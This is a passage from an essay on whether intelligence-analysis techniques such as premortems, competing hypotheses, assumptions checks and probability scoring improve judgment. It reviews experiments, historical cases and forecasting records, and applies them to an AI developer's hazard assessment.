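Other tests had similar results. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compares the competing-hypotheses technique with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into steps, and reports that neither improved accuracy. Users of the competing-hypotheses technique tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. According to Karvetski and Mandel, they did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap easier to see. A payments team would make this mistake if it counted slowdowns at six linked banks as six separate pieces of evidence. The most favourable result is from a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, in which the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for one's preferred view,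 but only among people who were not analysts. The experiment had 24 participants spread over four conditions.

Analysts may have less of this bias than the technique's designer assumed. In a 2024 study, researchers gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets problems in which the right choice depended on how they combined the evidence. About two thirds weighed evidence for and against each explanation, 19 percent relied only on evidence in favour, and 15 percent relied only on evidence against. Nearly all those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Three of the nine who relied only on evidence against, as the technique recommends, changed their answer in response.

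In the same study, 161 students and staff at a British university worked on similar problems in different layouts. They were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the matrix listed explanations down the side and evidence across the top, the reverse of the standard layout. In both experiments, however, the researchers had already labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The experiments therefore could not show whether analysts are biased earlier, when they may go wrong in deciding what evidence to look for or how to label it.

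### Arithmetic and training

In the trial with the tribes, the researchers improved the analysts' answers after the analysts had finished. They first made each analyst's probabilities consistent. For example, if someone gives four tribes 40, 50, 60 and 50 percent, the total is 200, and halving each number brings it to 100. The researchers' method, which finds the nearest set of consistent probabilities, cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the total, as in the example, would have cut it to 13. Correcting the answers and then averaging them across all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

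These gains look less impressive beside answers that take almost no analysis. Ignoring all 12 traits and giving every tribe 25 percent would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, and repeating the tribes' shares of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) would have produced an error of 9.5. After correction, a typical analyst was about as accurate as the equal odds, and the average of all 50 was about as accurate as the population shares. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, because combining more analysts brought the tribes closer to their correct order, which averaging random numbers would not do.

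Averaging is the more useful of the two methods for a developer. Three people can easily each write down a probability before they discuss a hazard. Making the probabilities add up to 100% works only when exactly one of the possibilities can be true. A developer can list the possible causes of a particular payments failure so that they meet this condition, but several hazards on a tracked list could happen in the same year.

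Short lessons in probability have also had good results. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts similar problems before and after brief instruction. The instruction used trees of imaginary cases, like the 1,000 situations in the calculation about the banks' reports. Afterward, the analysts' probabilities were more consistent with one another and with Bayes' theorem. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the share of analysts who, on all eight problems, chose the explanation they had rated more likely rose from 53 to 83 percent. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

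Two experiments from 2025 support training too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested most of the national risk analysts in a European country, whose forecasts help decide how the state prepares for wars and pandemics. Their work is closer to choosing hazards than students' evaluation of a lockdown plan is. But neither experiment tested a premortem, a matrix or any of the other named techniques, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

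### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy in strategic decisions. Decision-makers who received an expert's recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique generally did better than those who received only the recommendation. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed with the group. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas, and an assigned advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

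These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic and Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic. A company should therefore look for someone who believes the payments hazard belongs on the tracked list before it appoints someone to argue for it. If nobody does, an appointed critic is probably still better than none. An employee who sincerely disagrees with a safety team has to keep working there, and an assigned role offers some protection from the consequences. Laboratory experiments can hardly measure how much that protection is worth, because their groups usually consist of strangers who part within the hour.

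Other techniques have even less evidence behind them. No published controlled experiment appears to test whether a key assumptions check finds more false assumptions, or whether naming signposts in advance makes people change their minds sooner. In the competing-hypotheses trial, the technique's last step asked analysts to list signposts, or signs to watch for. Those who listed any were as likely to name signs that could support their conclusion as signs that could undermine it. The trial included no later events in its imaginary region, so it didn't test whether they would have responded to a sign when it came.

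### Looking for a danger that is not on the list

The 50 analysts knew that the detainee belonged to one of four tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. A safety team searching for new hazards has no complete list of possibilities and no known correct answers to check its work against. Such puzzles also don't test the first step of the competing-hypotheses technique, which is to think of explanations that nobody has considered. That step may be part of the technique's value, but its benefit is unproven and would have to be tested with a different kind of task.

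Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest to such a task in an experiment on premortems published in 2016. *The premortem* recounts that they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and counted only those above 70 on both scales as high quality.

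The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding serious risks that had been missed in that project. Participants had to come up with the risks themselves, as a safety team would, but the judging panel could still check them against actual events. Brainstorming was a fair comparison because many companies would otherwise use it.

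The 101 participants worked in teams whose members influenced one another, so the effective sample was roughly 20 teams, all working on the same scenario. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis on the experiment, reports that the premortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", so it may not have done better on every measure. The panel could recognise missed risks but had no comparable way to count false alarms, because a risk can be creative and plausible and still never occur. It is therefore unclear whether the premortem teams were better at seeing what could go wrong or more willing to list anything that might.

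A developer could repeat the experiment with one of its own older products. New employees who know little of the product's history would receive the information the company had at launch, and half the teams would hold a premortem while the others brainstormed. Judges would then compare each team's list with the incidents that followed, counting both the items that happened and those that never did. The teams assessing a torpedo at least knew what it was for, whereas customers put a general-purpose model to uses its developer did not plan. A team could examine the launch plan thoroughly without thinking of those uses.

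## Mirror-imaging and analogy in predicting how AI systems behave

To decide whether a hazard is real, a safety team has to predict what a model will do in untested situations. A team that knows too little about how the model works may fall into mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the model reasons as the team does. Heuer describes two cases from American intelligence. In 1977, US agencies saw evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could use such a weapon. In 1998, experts expected fear of American sanctions to keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but it tested them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

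Heuer allows that an analyst who cannot find out how the other side thinks may have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but he advises putting little confidence in the result.

### The Cuba estimate of 1962

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They wrote that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by placing medium-range missiles there, but that doing so would not fit its past practice or current policy. On 14 October American aircraft photographed the missile sites.

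Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises. They also knew how angry Americans were about the communist government in Cuba and assumed Soviet leaders knew it too, so the gamble looked close to suicidal to them. Kent wrote that the office missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

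He was annoyed by the suggestion that he had forgotten to think like a Russian, because he considered seeing the world through the other side's eyes the first rule of the trade, and his Soviet specialists had tried to follow it. He also doubted that red teams would help. One intelligence service had staffed a mock Kremlin partly with former communists, and their solutions followed Marxist doctrine perfectly but were ones no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

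Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that the analysts still imagined the Soviet leader as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American opinion as well as they did. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone challenged that premise. Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were working. Smith thinks an assumptions check would have led the analysts to ask how well Moscow understood American feeling, and they might then have qualified their prediction.

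This is a subtler error than the one about South Africa. Kent's analysts knew that the Soviet Union had different aims from their own, but they wrongly assumed that its leaders had the same information and would weigh the risks in the same way. Smith concludes that knowing about mirror-imaging is not enough and that analysts need a structured technique to avoid it. Kent's account makes the first claim hard to dispute, but one case is not enough to support the second. Kent says that his way of reasoning had given correct answers in hundreds of other estimates, and nobody knows how many of those analysts would have got wrong if they had doubted their reasoning more.

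### Lessons from the wrong event

People also fill gaps with a past event that seems similar. While President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to intervene massively in Vietnam, he scribbled to himself, "To give in = another Munich". He meant the 1938 meeting at which Britain gave way to Hitler. Senator Mike Mansfield told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, explains that the comparison was so powerful because it gave Johnson ready answers about how much was at stake, whether it was right to fight and whether force would work. It also drew attention to similarities, which made crucial differences easy to miss.

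Khong's earlier book, *Analogies at War* (1992), draws on interviews with officials and declassified documents to argue that leaders use analogies to make decisions, not just to justify them afterwards. He finds that comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can account for the choices America made in Vietnam.

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises a remedy that the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed in 1986. Decision-makers first list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, they write down the likenesses and differences. May's rule was that if they could not find at least three of each, they should keep talking. They also ask what new evidence would change a presumption, which is known as "Alexander's question".

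The question comes from the American swine flu programme of 1976. Two recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the virus resembled the one scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to immunise every American. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Swine Flu Affair*, more than 40 million people received the vaccine, and the disease never reappeared.

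Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the decision for the health secretary. In *Reflections*, a chapter published by the National Academies, they describe officials acting "with 1918 in their heads". An adviser named Alexander had asked what evidence would make them change course, and to what, but the advisory committee did not answer. David Sencer, who ran the government's disease control centre, had set a single two-week deadline for deciding both whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people, though only the first decision was that urgent. The government could have made the vaccine and used a second outbreak as the signpost for starting vaccinations.

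Donato cites President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis as an example of good practice. Kennedy's advisers examined and dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade, while a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped persuade him not to launch a sudden air strike. The advisers were unusually careful with history, but they met 24 years before Neustadt and May published their method, so their success is not a test of the method's lists.

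### Experiments on what people expect of AI

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

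Most random pairs of questions produced no revision, but the revisions people did make were consistent enough for the researchers to train a small program to predict them. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, the program correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time.

The researchers then compared these predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. Their score for each question was

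score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the probability that a person would give to a correct answer, y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Setting α to 1 describes a user who relies on a model when at least 50 percent sure of it. Setting α to 99 describes one who wants to be 99 percent sure. The researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

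With α at 1, the most capable model, GPT-4, scored highest at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest at 0.466. With α at 99, GPT-4 came last at 0.379 and Alpaca first at 0.392. The paper emphasises this reversal, but the gap at 99 is only 0.013, and the expectations came from a program that imitated people. The level of the scores at that setting is more worrying, because nearly all the weight falls on questions a model got wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people would have given those wrong answers roughly a 60 percent chance of being right.

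The language model Llama-2 70B worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. A person who solved the first would nearly always solve the second, so it is easy to see why people mistakenly expect the same of a model.

A more capable model can do worse in practice if people trust it with too much. Vafa and his co-authors imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, but they trust the second with all of mathematics, and it fails at single-variable calculus, which most students learn first.

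People seem to judge AI by which tasks humans find hard. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants treated a failure on an easy task, or a success on a difficult one, as highly informative about the system's overall ability. Yet an AI can fail tasks that humans find easy and still perform well overall. For a developer, misreading failures is more dangerous than misreading successes, because a team that watches a model fail at something a child could do may conclude that the model cannot help with a weapon and dismiss the hazard without testing for it.

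No one appears to have repeated Vafa's study with the models of 2025 or 2026, which would answer far more of its questions correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), the closest newer work, measures mirror-imaging directly. Participants predicted what an AI would choose in a series of decision problems, and tended to expect it to choose what they would choose themselves. Another 300 people predicted the choices of other people instead. Participants projected their own preferences onto AI about as strongly as onto humans (the ratio between the two ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 across the problems), but the average predictions of other humans were substantially more accurate.

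### Nuclear weapons, pathogens, employees and animals

People who discuss AI hazards often compare AI to other technologies and to living creatures. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 such comparisons and describes the policy concerns that each one emphasises. The list includes nuclear weapons and animals but not pathogens or employees, though it does include the "agent", who is close to an employee in acting for someone else and possibly having other interests.

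| People compare AI with | Hazards they then notice | Hazards they may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Races between states, spread to more countries | Accidents in ordinary commercial use, with no attacker and no state involved |
| **Pathogens** | Escape from a laboratory, copying that no one can stop | Harm by a model that stays exactly where its developer put it |
| **Employees** | Disobedience, theft, conflicts of interest | Thousands of identical copies making one mistake together |
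| **Animals** | Unpredictable behaviour, disputes over who is liable | Skilled planning, or expert help to a criminal |

An analogy can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Security researchers often publish software flaws so that defenders can fix them. Maas points out that people who apply this practice to AI may forget that the social weaknesses an AI system could exploit are much harder to fix.

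Wording probably influences people's views without determining them. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", but a majority in both groups favoured them.

May's rule would be easy to apply here. The payments company's agent resembles an employee in that it reads private records, follows instructions and can misunderstand them. It differs in that it exists in several million copies, has no career to lose, and has skill at one task that doesn't reliably predict its skill at the next. A manager who thought only of the likenesses would guard against theft by the agent. Considering the number of copies would lead the manager to the safety team's worry about synchronised payments.

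### When human intuition works

Analogies to people can still be useful, because language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and their output should often resemble what a person would produce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. One is to read human tendencies into a model too easily. The other is to dismiss an ability because the model does not show it in a human way, or to demand a standard that people would not meet either. A model that has an ability may still fail a test of it because of the prompt's format, much as a child may fail a test because she misunderstood the wording.

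People sometimes overestimate how much AI differs from a human. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) expected AI to speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to speed up only 5. The AI saved them an average of 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones.

If training on human text makes models predictable, the effect should be clearest in everyday choices, which people write about constantly. The 2025 experiment on decision problems tested such choices, and people predicted the AI less well than they predicted each other, though their intuition may still beat a blind guess. The argument is even weaker for predicting the limits of a model's ability, because a model can learn to imitate an expert's prose without having the same strengths and weaknesses as the expert. Llama-2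 70B's failure on the second football problem is consistent with this. GPT-4's high score with α at 1 need not mean that people's intuition is accurate, because a model that is usually right will fit optimistic expectations even if nobody can guess where it will fail.

A team can reasonably start from what a person would do, especially when predicting what a model will write, as long as it labels the prediction an assumption and then tests it.

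### An assumptions check for mirror-imaging

For a model, a key assumptions check would put these questions to each premise:

- **Would we believe this if we had never met a person?** The payments team assumed that agents behave differently because their owners do. Human customers hear a rumour at different times and argue about it at home, while identical agents may read it in the same second.
- **What are we assuming the model knows?** Kent's analysts never asked this about Moscow. An agent may not know that a report is false, or that a million copies of it are about to act on the same report.
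- **Did we infer one ability from another?** If the team concluded that the model cannot do a hard task because it failed an easy one, it should test the hard task directly.
- **Did the model fail because of the test?** The team should try other prompts, and give the model the instructions and practice that a human would get.
- **Are we relying on the model's own estimate?** *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every one was overconfident.
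- **What result would change our minds, and to what?** This is Alexander's question, and the team should answer it before running any test.

The payments team can run the test that its devil's advocate proposed on 10,000 copies of the agent, whereas Kent could not put Khrushchev through the same crisis repeatedly. The team might agree beforehand to start tracking the hazard if more than 500 copies try to move money within a minute.

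## Reviews of the techniques inside intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have promoted structured techniques heavily since they misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war. But in 2014, RAND researchers interviewed staff from several agencies and found none that routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques helped. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) tried out a way to measure both by reading 63 finished reports, including some from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies.

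| Reports | Number read | Used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| **Total** | **63** | **18** |

The share across all intelligence reports is probably lower, because the reviewers favoured long papers and an agency known for its interest in the techniques. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since nearly all included a note on research design.

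Ten of the 18 reports used alternative scenarios. None, as far as the reviewers could tell, used the analysis of competing hypotheses, so the experiments on that technique are little help in judging the reports that officials were reading. One CIA paper used a key assumptions check to test the four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. The reviewers admired the paper but doubted that it would suit a senior official who wanted a single most likely outcome.

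Stephen Coulthart, who studies intelligence analysis, surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. A third said they never used the techniques, although by his account a 2004 law requires analysts to use them. Training had the strongest link with use (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by belief in the techniques' value (0.23). Time pressure had no significant link, even though almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. The survey may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or analysts may blame a lack of time when they don't use techniques they were never taught. In a later, smaller survey at a centre where American agencies share intelligence, Coulthart and his co-authors found that most analysts considered the techniques useful, but not for themselves.

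### Better-looking reports

Artner and colleagues judged the reports by the official standards for American intelligence analysis, which include describing how reliable sources are, separating assumptions from judgments, arguing logically and considering alternatives. Reports that used a technique and reports that didn't both did fairly well overall. Those that used one were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at logical argument, and clearly better at considering alternatives. The others mostly assumed that current trends would continue.

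The clearest advantage results partly from the format, because a paper organised around alternative scenarios will contain alternatives whether or not they are good ones. The reviewers also knew which reports had used a technique. Analysts chose when to use a technique, so the reports that used one may have had more careful authors or more open-ended subjects. Most of the scenario papers did not explain where the scenarios came from, and their signposts were sometimes too general for anyone to observe.

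Coulthart also reviewed the research on 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses, but the British researchers found no gain in accuracy when they tested the last of these with 50 analysts. Coulthart concluded that weighing evidence well seems to matter more than looking for evidence against each explanation, which fits the British researchers' suspicion that the scoring rule was at fault. He also found that people are less creative when they work face to face, which supports the premortem's rule that everyone first writes alone.

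Artner and colleagues did not assess accuracy in their review. To grade a report's accuracy, a reviewer must know the subject and what eventually happened, and analysts can score well on a simple count of correct judgments by making easy ones. They suggested choosing cases in which the facts emerged later, such as a secret weapon whose properties became known when a foreign army used it in battle. Reviewers could then check whether a technique had helped analysts reach the right answer when the conventional view was wrong. Such a study would be directly relevant to technological surprise, but the agencies did not fund a continuation.

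### Early attempts to keep score

American analysts had tried to grade their own estimates long before. Between 1955 and 1962, Sherman Kent's office and the agencies that contributed to its estimates completed about 150 "validity studies", which compared old estimates with later events. Most concluded that the main judgments had held up. The studies gave no percentages, and no common criteria for a valid judgment have been found.

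The most revealing review was a 1958 study in which Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, examined estimates on the Soviet Union. He found hundreds of judgments, most of them sound, and three serious errors. The analysts had failed to foresee the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955, and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. Smith was struck by how many of the worst errors came from resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

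The programme lapsed, to Kent's relief. In 1969 Smith argued that a full tally would require checking at least 25,000 judgments from nearly 20 years, and that many of them had been too easy for the result to mean much. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reply that four people could keep up by each grading one judgment a day. At that rate, they would need a fifth person to avoid working most weekends. Friedman and Zeckhauser respond to the objection that every intelligence question is unique by saying that this is why agencies rely on judgment and need to know how good it is.

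A single estimate of 70 percent is hard to call right or wrong. Among 100 such estimates, however, about 70 of the events should occur. A common way to grade estimates is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. An estimate of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 90 percent and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Scores are comparable only between people who face similar questions, because they are not adjusted for difficulty. Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on coin tosses, but anyone who knows the odds can average about 0.07 when predicting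 whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace.

Friedman and Zeckhauser complained that the agencies graded how analysts reasoned but not how often they were right. By 2016 the office that oversees the agencies had begun grading the accuracy of key judgments in its annual reviews. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the CIA also tracks its judgments, and that its success rate is like a baseball fielder's, usually well above 90 percent, rather than a batter's, near 30 percent. Outsiders cannot check this without the underlying figures.

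### What the scores show

Outside researchers have measured the accuracy of some intelligence forecasts. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a study by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman from the American research organisation MITRE, examined ten publicly available products, including the declassified key judgments of two national estimates. Forecast events occurred more often when the products used more certain language.

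The fullest record comes from Canada. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to the forecasts in their internal drafts, and outside experts later recorded what had happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts. Ninety-four percent fell on the correct side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Using the overall frequency of the events as the probability for every forecast would have scored 0.240.

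The analysts' probabilities were too cautious, differing from the actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. Moving them closer to 0 and 100 percent would have cut the gap to 4.2 points. About a fifth of the forecasts with probabilities were too vague to grade definitively, but including them with partial credit raised the average Brier score only to 0.090.

Some of the questions may have been easy. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most people would probably have said something similar. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and found no evidence that easy topics explained the good results. Comparing the forecasts with a constant prediction of no change would be a tougher test, but Mandel and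 Barnes did not do this in their 2014 study.

Friedman's 2025 survey, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports much worse results. At four military colleges, 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better), so the typical official would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything, which scores 0.25. Two minutes of training improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than 0.25.

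The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, while others estimated the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. The payments team could make the same mistake by giving a higher probability of a jam when asked how likely the agents are to jam the payment system than when asked how likely the system is to keep running.

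The two studies measured different things. The officials gave quick answers to 30 or 40 questions that somebody else had chosen, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own region, chose what to forecast and had to defend their forecasts to their managers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made the analysts careful, but the data cannot separate its effect from that of expertise or the choice of questions. A developer should still trust a written estimate that colleagues have challenged more than a number somebody offers in a meeting.

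Of the earlier work Friedman describes, Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons is the most closely related to technological surprise. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

### A prediction market that few analysts cited

In 2010 the American intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded contracts that awarded points if an event occurred. If a contract that awarded 1 point traded at 0.60, the price implied a roughly 60 percent chance of the event. The market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and each forecast could be scored for accuracy.

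Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, posted the same questions on a prediction market, and found the market more accurate. Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell* that the evidence did not yet justify that conclusion. The reports used words such as "likely", which other analysts had to translate into numbers, so some of the reports' apparent error may have come from the translation.

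The market might have closed even if it had clearly won. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a while, then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency's leaders considered running a finished system to be outside their job, and funding ended in 2020.

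The researchers interviewed 25 people who knew the market or a related forecasting project. Sixty percent blamed bureaucratic politics, 56 percent a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48 percent ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent said the tools were too hard to use, and another 8 percent said people distrusted a method they could not follow. Some thought analysts and middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. One complained that the tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", and an analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues without a real job. To address the lack of interest, interviewees most often suggested a powerful sponsor who would ask to see the forecasts. These are opinions, mostly from people with ties to forecasting projects, but they had little reason to play down the tools' technical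 faults as the cause.

Stebbins and colleagues propose in a 2026 RAND paper to add forecasting to methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis. This could make the vague signposts in the scenario papers more specific. The payments team would record a probability that two banks will report bunched transfers by 30 June, instead of writing that pressure on banks may grow. The scenario would give managers reasons, which a market price alone does not provide. Analysts would still be afraid of having their forecasts on record, so a developer's managers would have to ask for the probabilities and avoid punishing people for a single bad forecast.

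### Events that nobody forecast

The Canadian analysts' score of 94 percent covers only events that somebody wrote about. If a war had broken out that no report mentioned, the score would not have changed. Artner and colleagues could tell whether a report considered several outcomes, but not whether the eventual outcome was among them.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts enter every estimate in a central log, with its date and probability. After a surprise, anyone could then check whether the agency had considered the event, how early, and how likely it had seemed. A developer could keep the same log for hazards, including those it left off the tracked list. If agents later jammed a payment system, the log would show whether the developer had missed the hazard, thought it unlikely, or failed to act on it.

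## Scoring the US Global Trends reports

The National Intelligence Council also looked much further ahead. Between 1997 and 2021 it published seven editions of *Global Trends*, about one per presidential term, each describing the world 13 to 19 years later. Unlike most intelligence forecasts, these were public, so anyone can compare them with what happened and look for what the Council left out.

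In *Global Trends: Peering into the Future* (2021), Gregory Treverton, who chaired the Council in President Obama's second term, gives a practical reason for publishing the reports. Officials would not have read a long secret paper about the distant future, but press attention made them ask their assistants what the Council was doing. Secret information also helps little in looking more than a year or so ahead, so the Council asked outsiders. For the 2017 edition, its staff consulted more than 2,000 people and visited more than 30 countries.

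The method changed with each edition. In *Global Trends 2015*, published in December 2000, the Council mostly extrapolated trends to forecast population, but relied on experts' views for science and technology. The 2021 edition starts with population, environment, economics and technology, considers how people and governments might respond, and ends with five scenarios for 2040. The Council's staff write in its foreword that they do not offer a specific prediction and want to help readers "prepare for an array of possible futures".

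That disclaimer doesn't cover every sentence in the series. In *Key Global Trends* (2017), an annex to the sixth edition, the Council wrote that world population would grow by almost 20 percent to 8.8 billion by 2035. This is an ordinary prediction that anyone can check in 2035.

### Right direction, wrong speed

Before starting the fifth edition, the Council commissioned an academic study of the first four. According to its summary, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the Council had correctly foreseen China's rise and Russia's decline, but that China's power had "consistently increased faster than expected". Across the four reports, the Council tended to underestimate rates of change. The reviewers also wanted more about crises and second- and third-order consequences. The Council chose which findings to publish, but had no obvious reason to invent criticism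 of itself.

A developer that made the same error would identify the right hazards but misjudge when they would arrive. If it expected a dangerous ability in five years and scheduled the first tests for year four, it would be unprepared if the ability arrived in two.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, were harsher. In *Trending Upward* (2012), they argue that the Council often based its forecasts on the conventional wisdom of the day. In 1997 the Council judged that internal problems would keep China from becoming the dominant military power in its region by 2010, and it made similar statements in 2000. These judgments were technically correct, but the Council did not fully embrace the idea of a rising China until 2004, when the rise was already obvious.

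David Gordon, a main author of the 2000 edition, remembers it differently. He told Kedar Pavgi, for *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, that the edition was fundamentally right about China's growing importance, at a time when few people took it for granted. The Council did write in that edition that China would be able to use combined naval and air forces against Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Gordon credits the Council with foreseeing that China would become more important, while Horowitz and Tetlock also ask whether it foresaw how much more.

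The clearest error in the Global Trends reports is the 1997 forecast that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years and military tension on the peninsula would disappear. Their clearest success is the forecast that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, though it came true because the United States invaded. Neither edition written before the September 2001 attacks mentioned al-Qaeda.

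Horowitz and Tetlock also counted hedges and found that the Council used the word "could" 110 times in the 2004 edition and 220 times in the 2008 edition. In 2000 the Council listed a full page of possible shocks, including an alliance of China, India and Russia that did not form and turmoil in Egypt, which later occurred. Someone can always pick an entry from such a list afterwards and call it a correct forecast.

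They still thought the caveats were honest, because research suggested that experts looking five years ahead did only marginally better than chance. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, warns against exaggerating that research. Experts in Tetlock's earlier study struggled to beat simple extrapolation, but the study did not show that they did no better than chance.

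Horowitz and Tetlock's remedy was for contributors to write down individual probabilities, average them and name signposts for each scenario. Tetlock had a stake in this advice because he was leading a team in a government forecasting tournament that used some of these methods. But he and Horowitz admitted that the methods might not make forecasts 15 or 20 years ahead more accurate, and argued that the Council would benefit even from finding out that they didn't.

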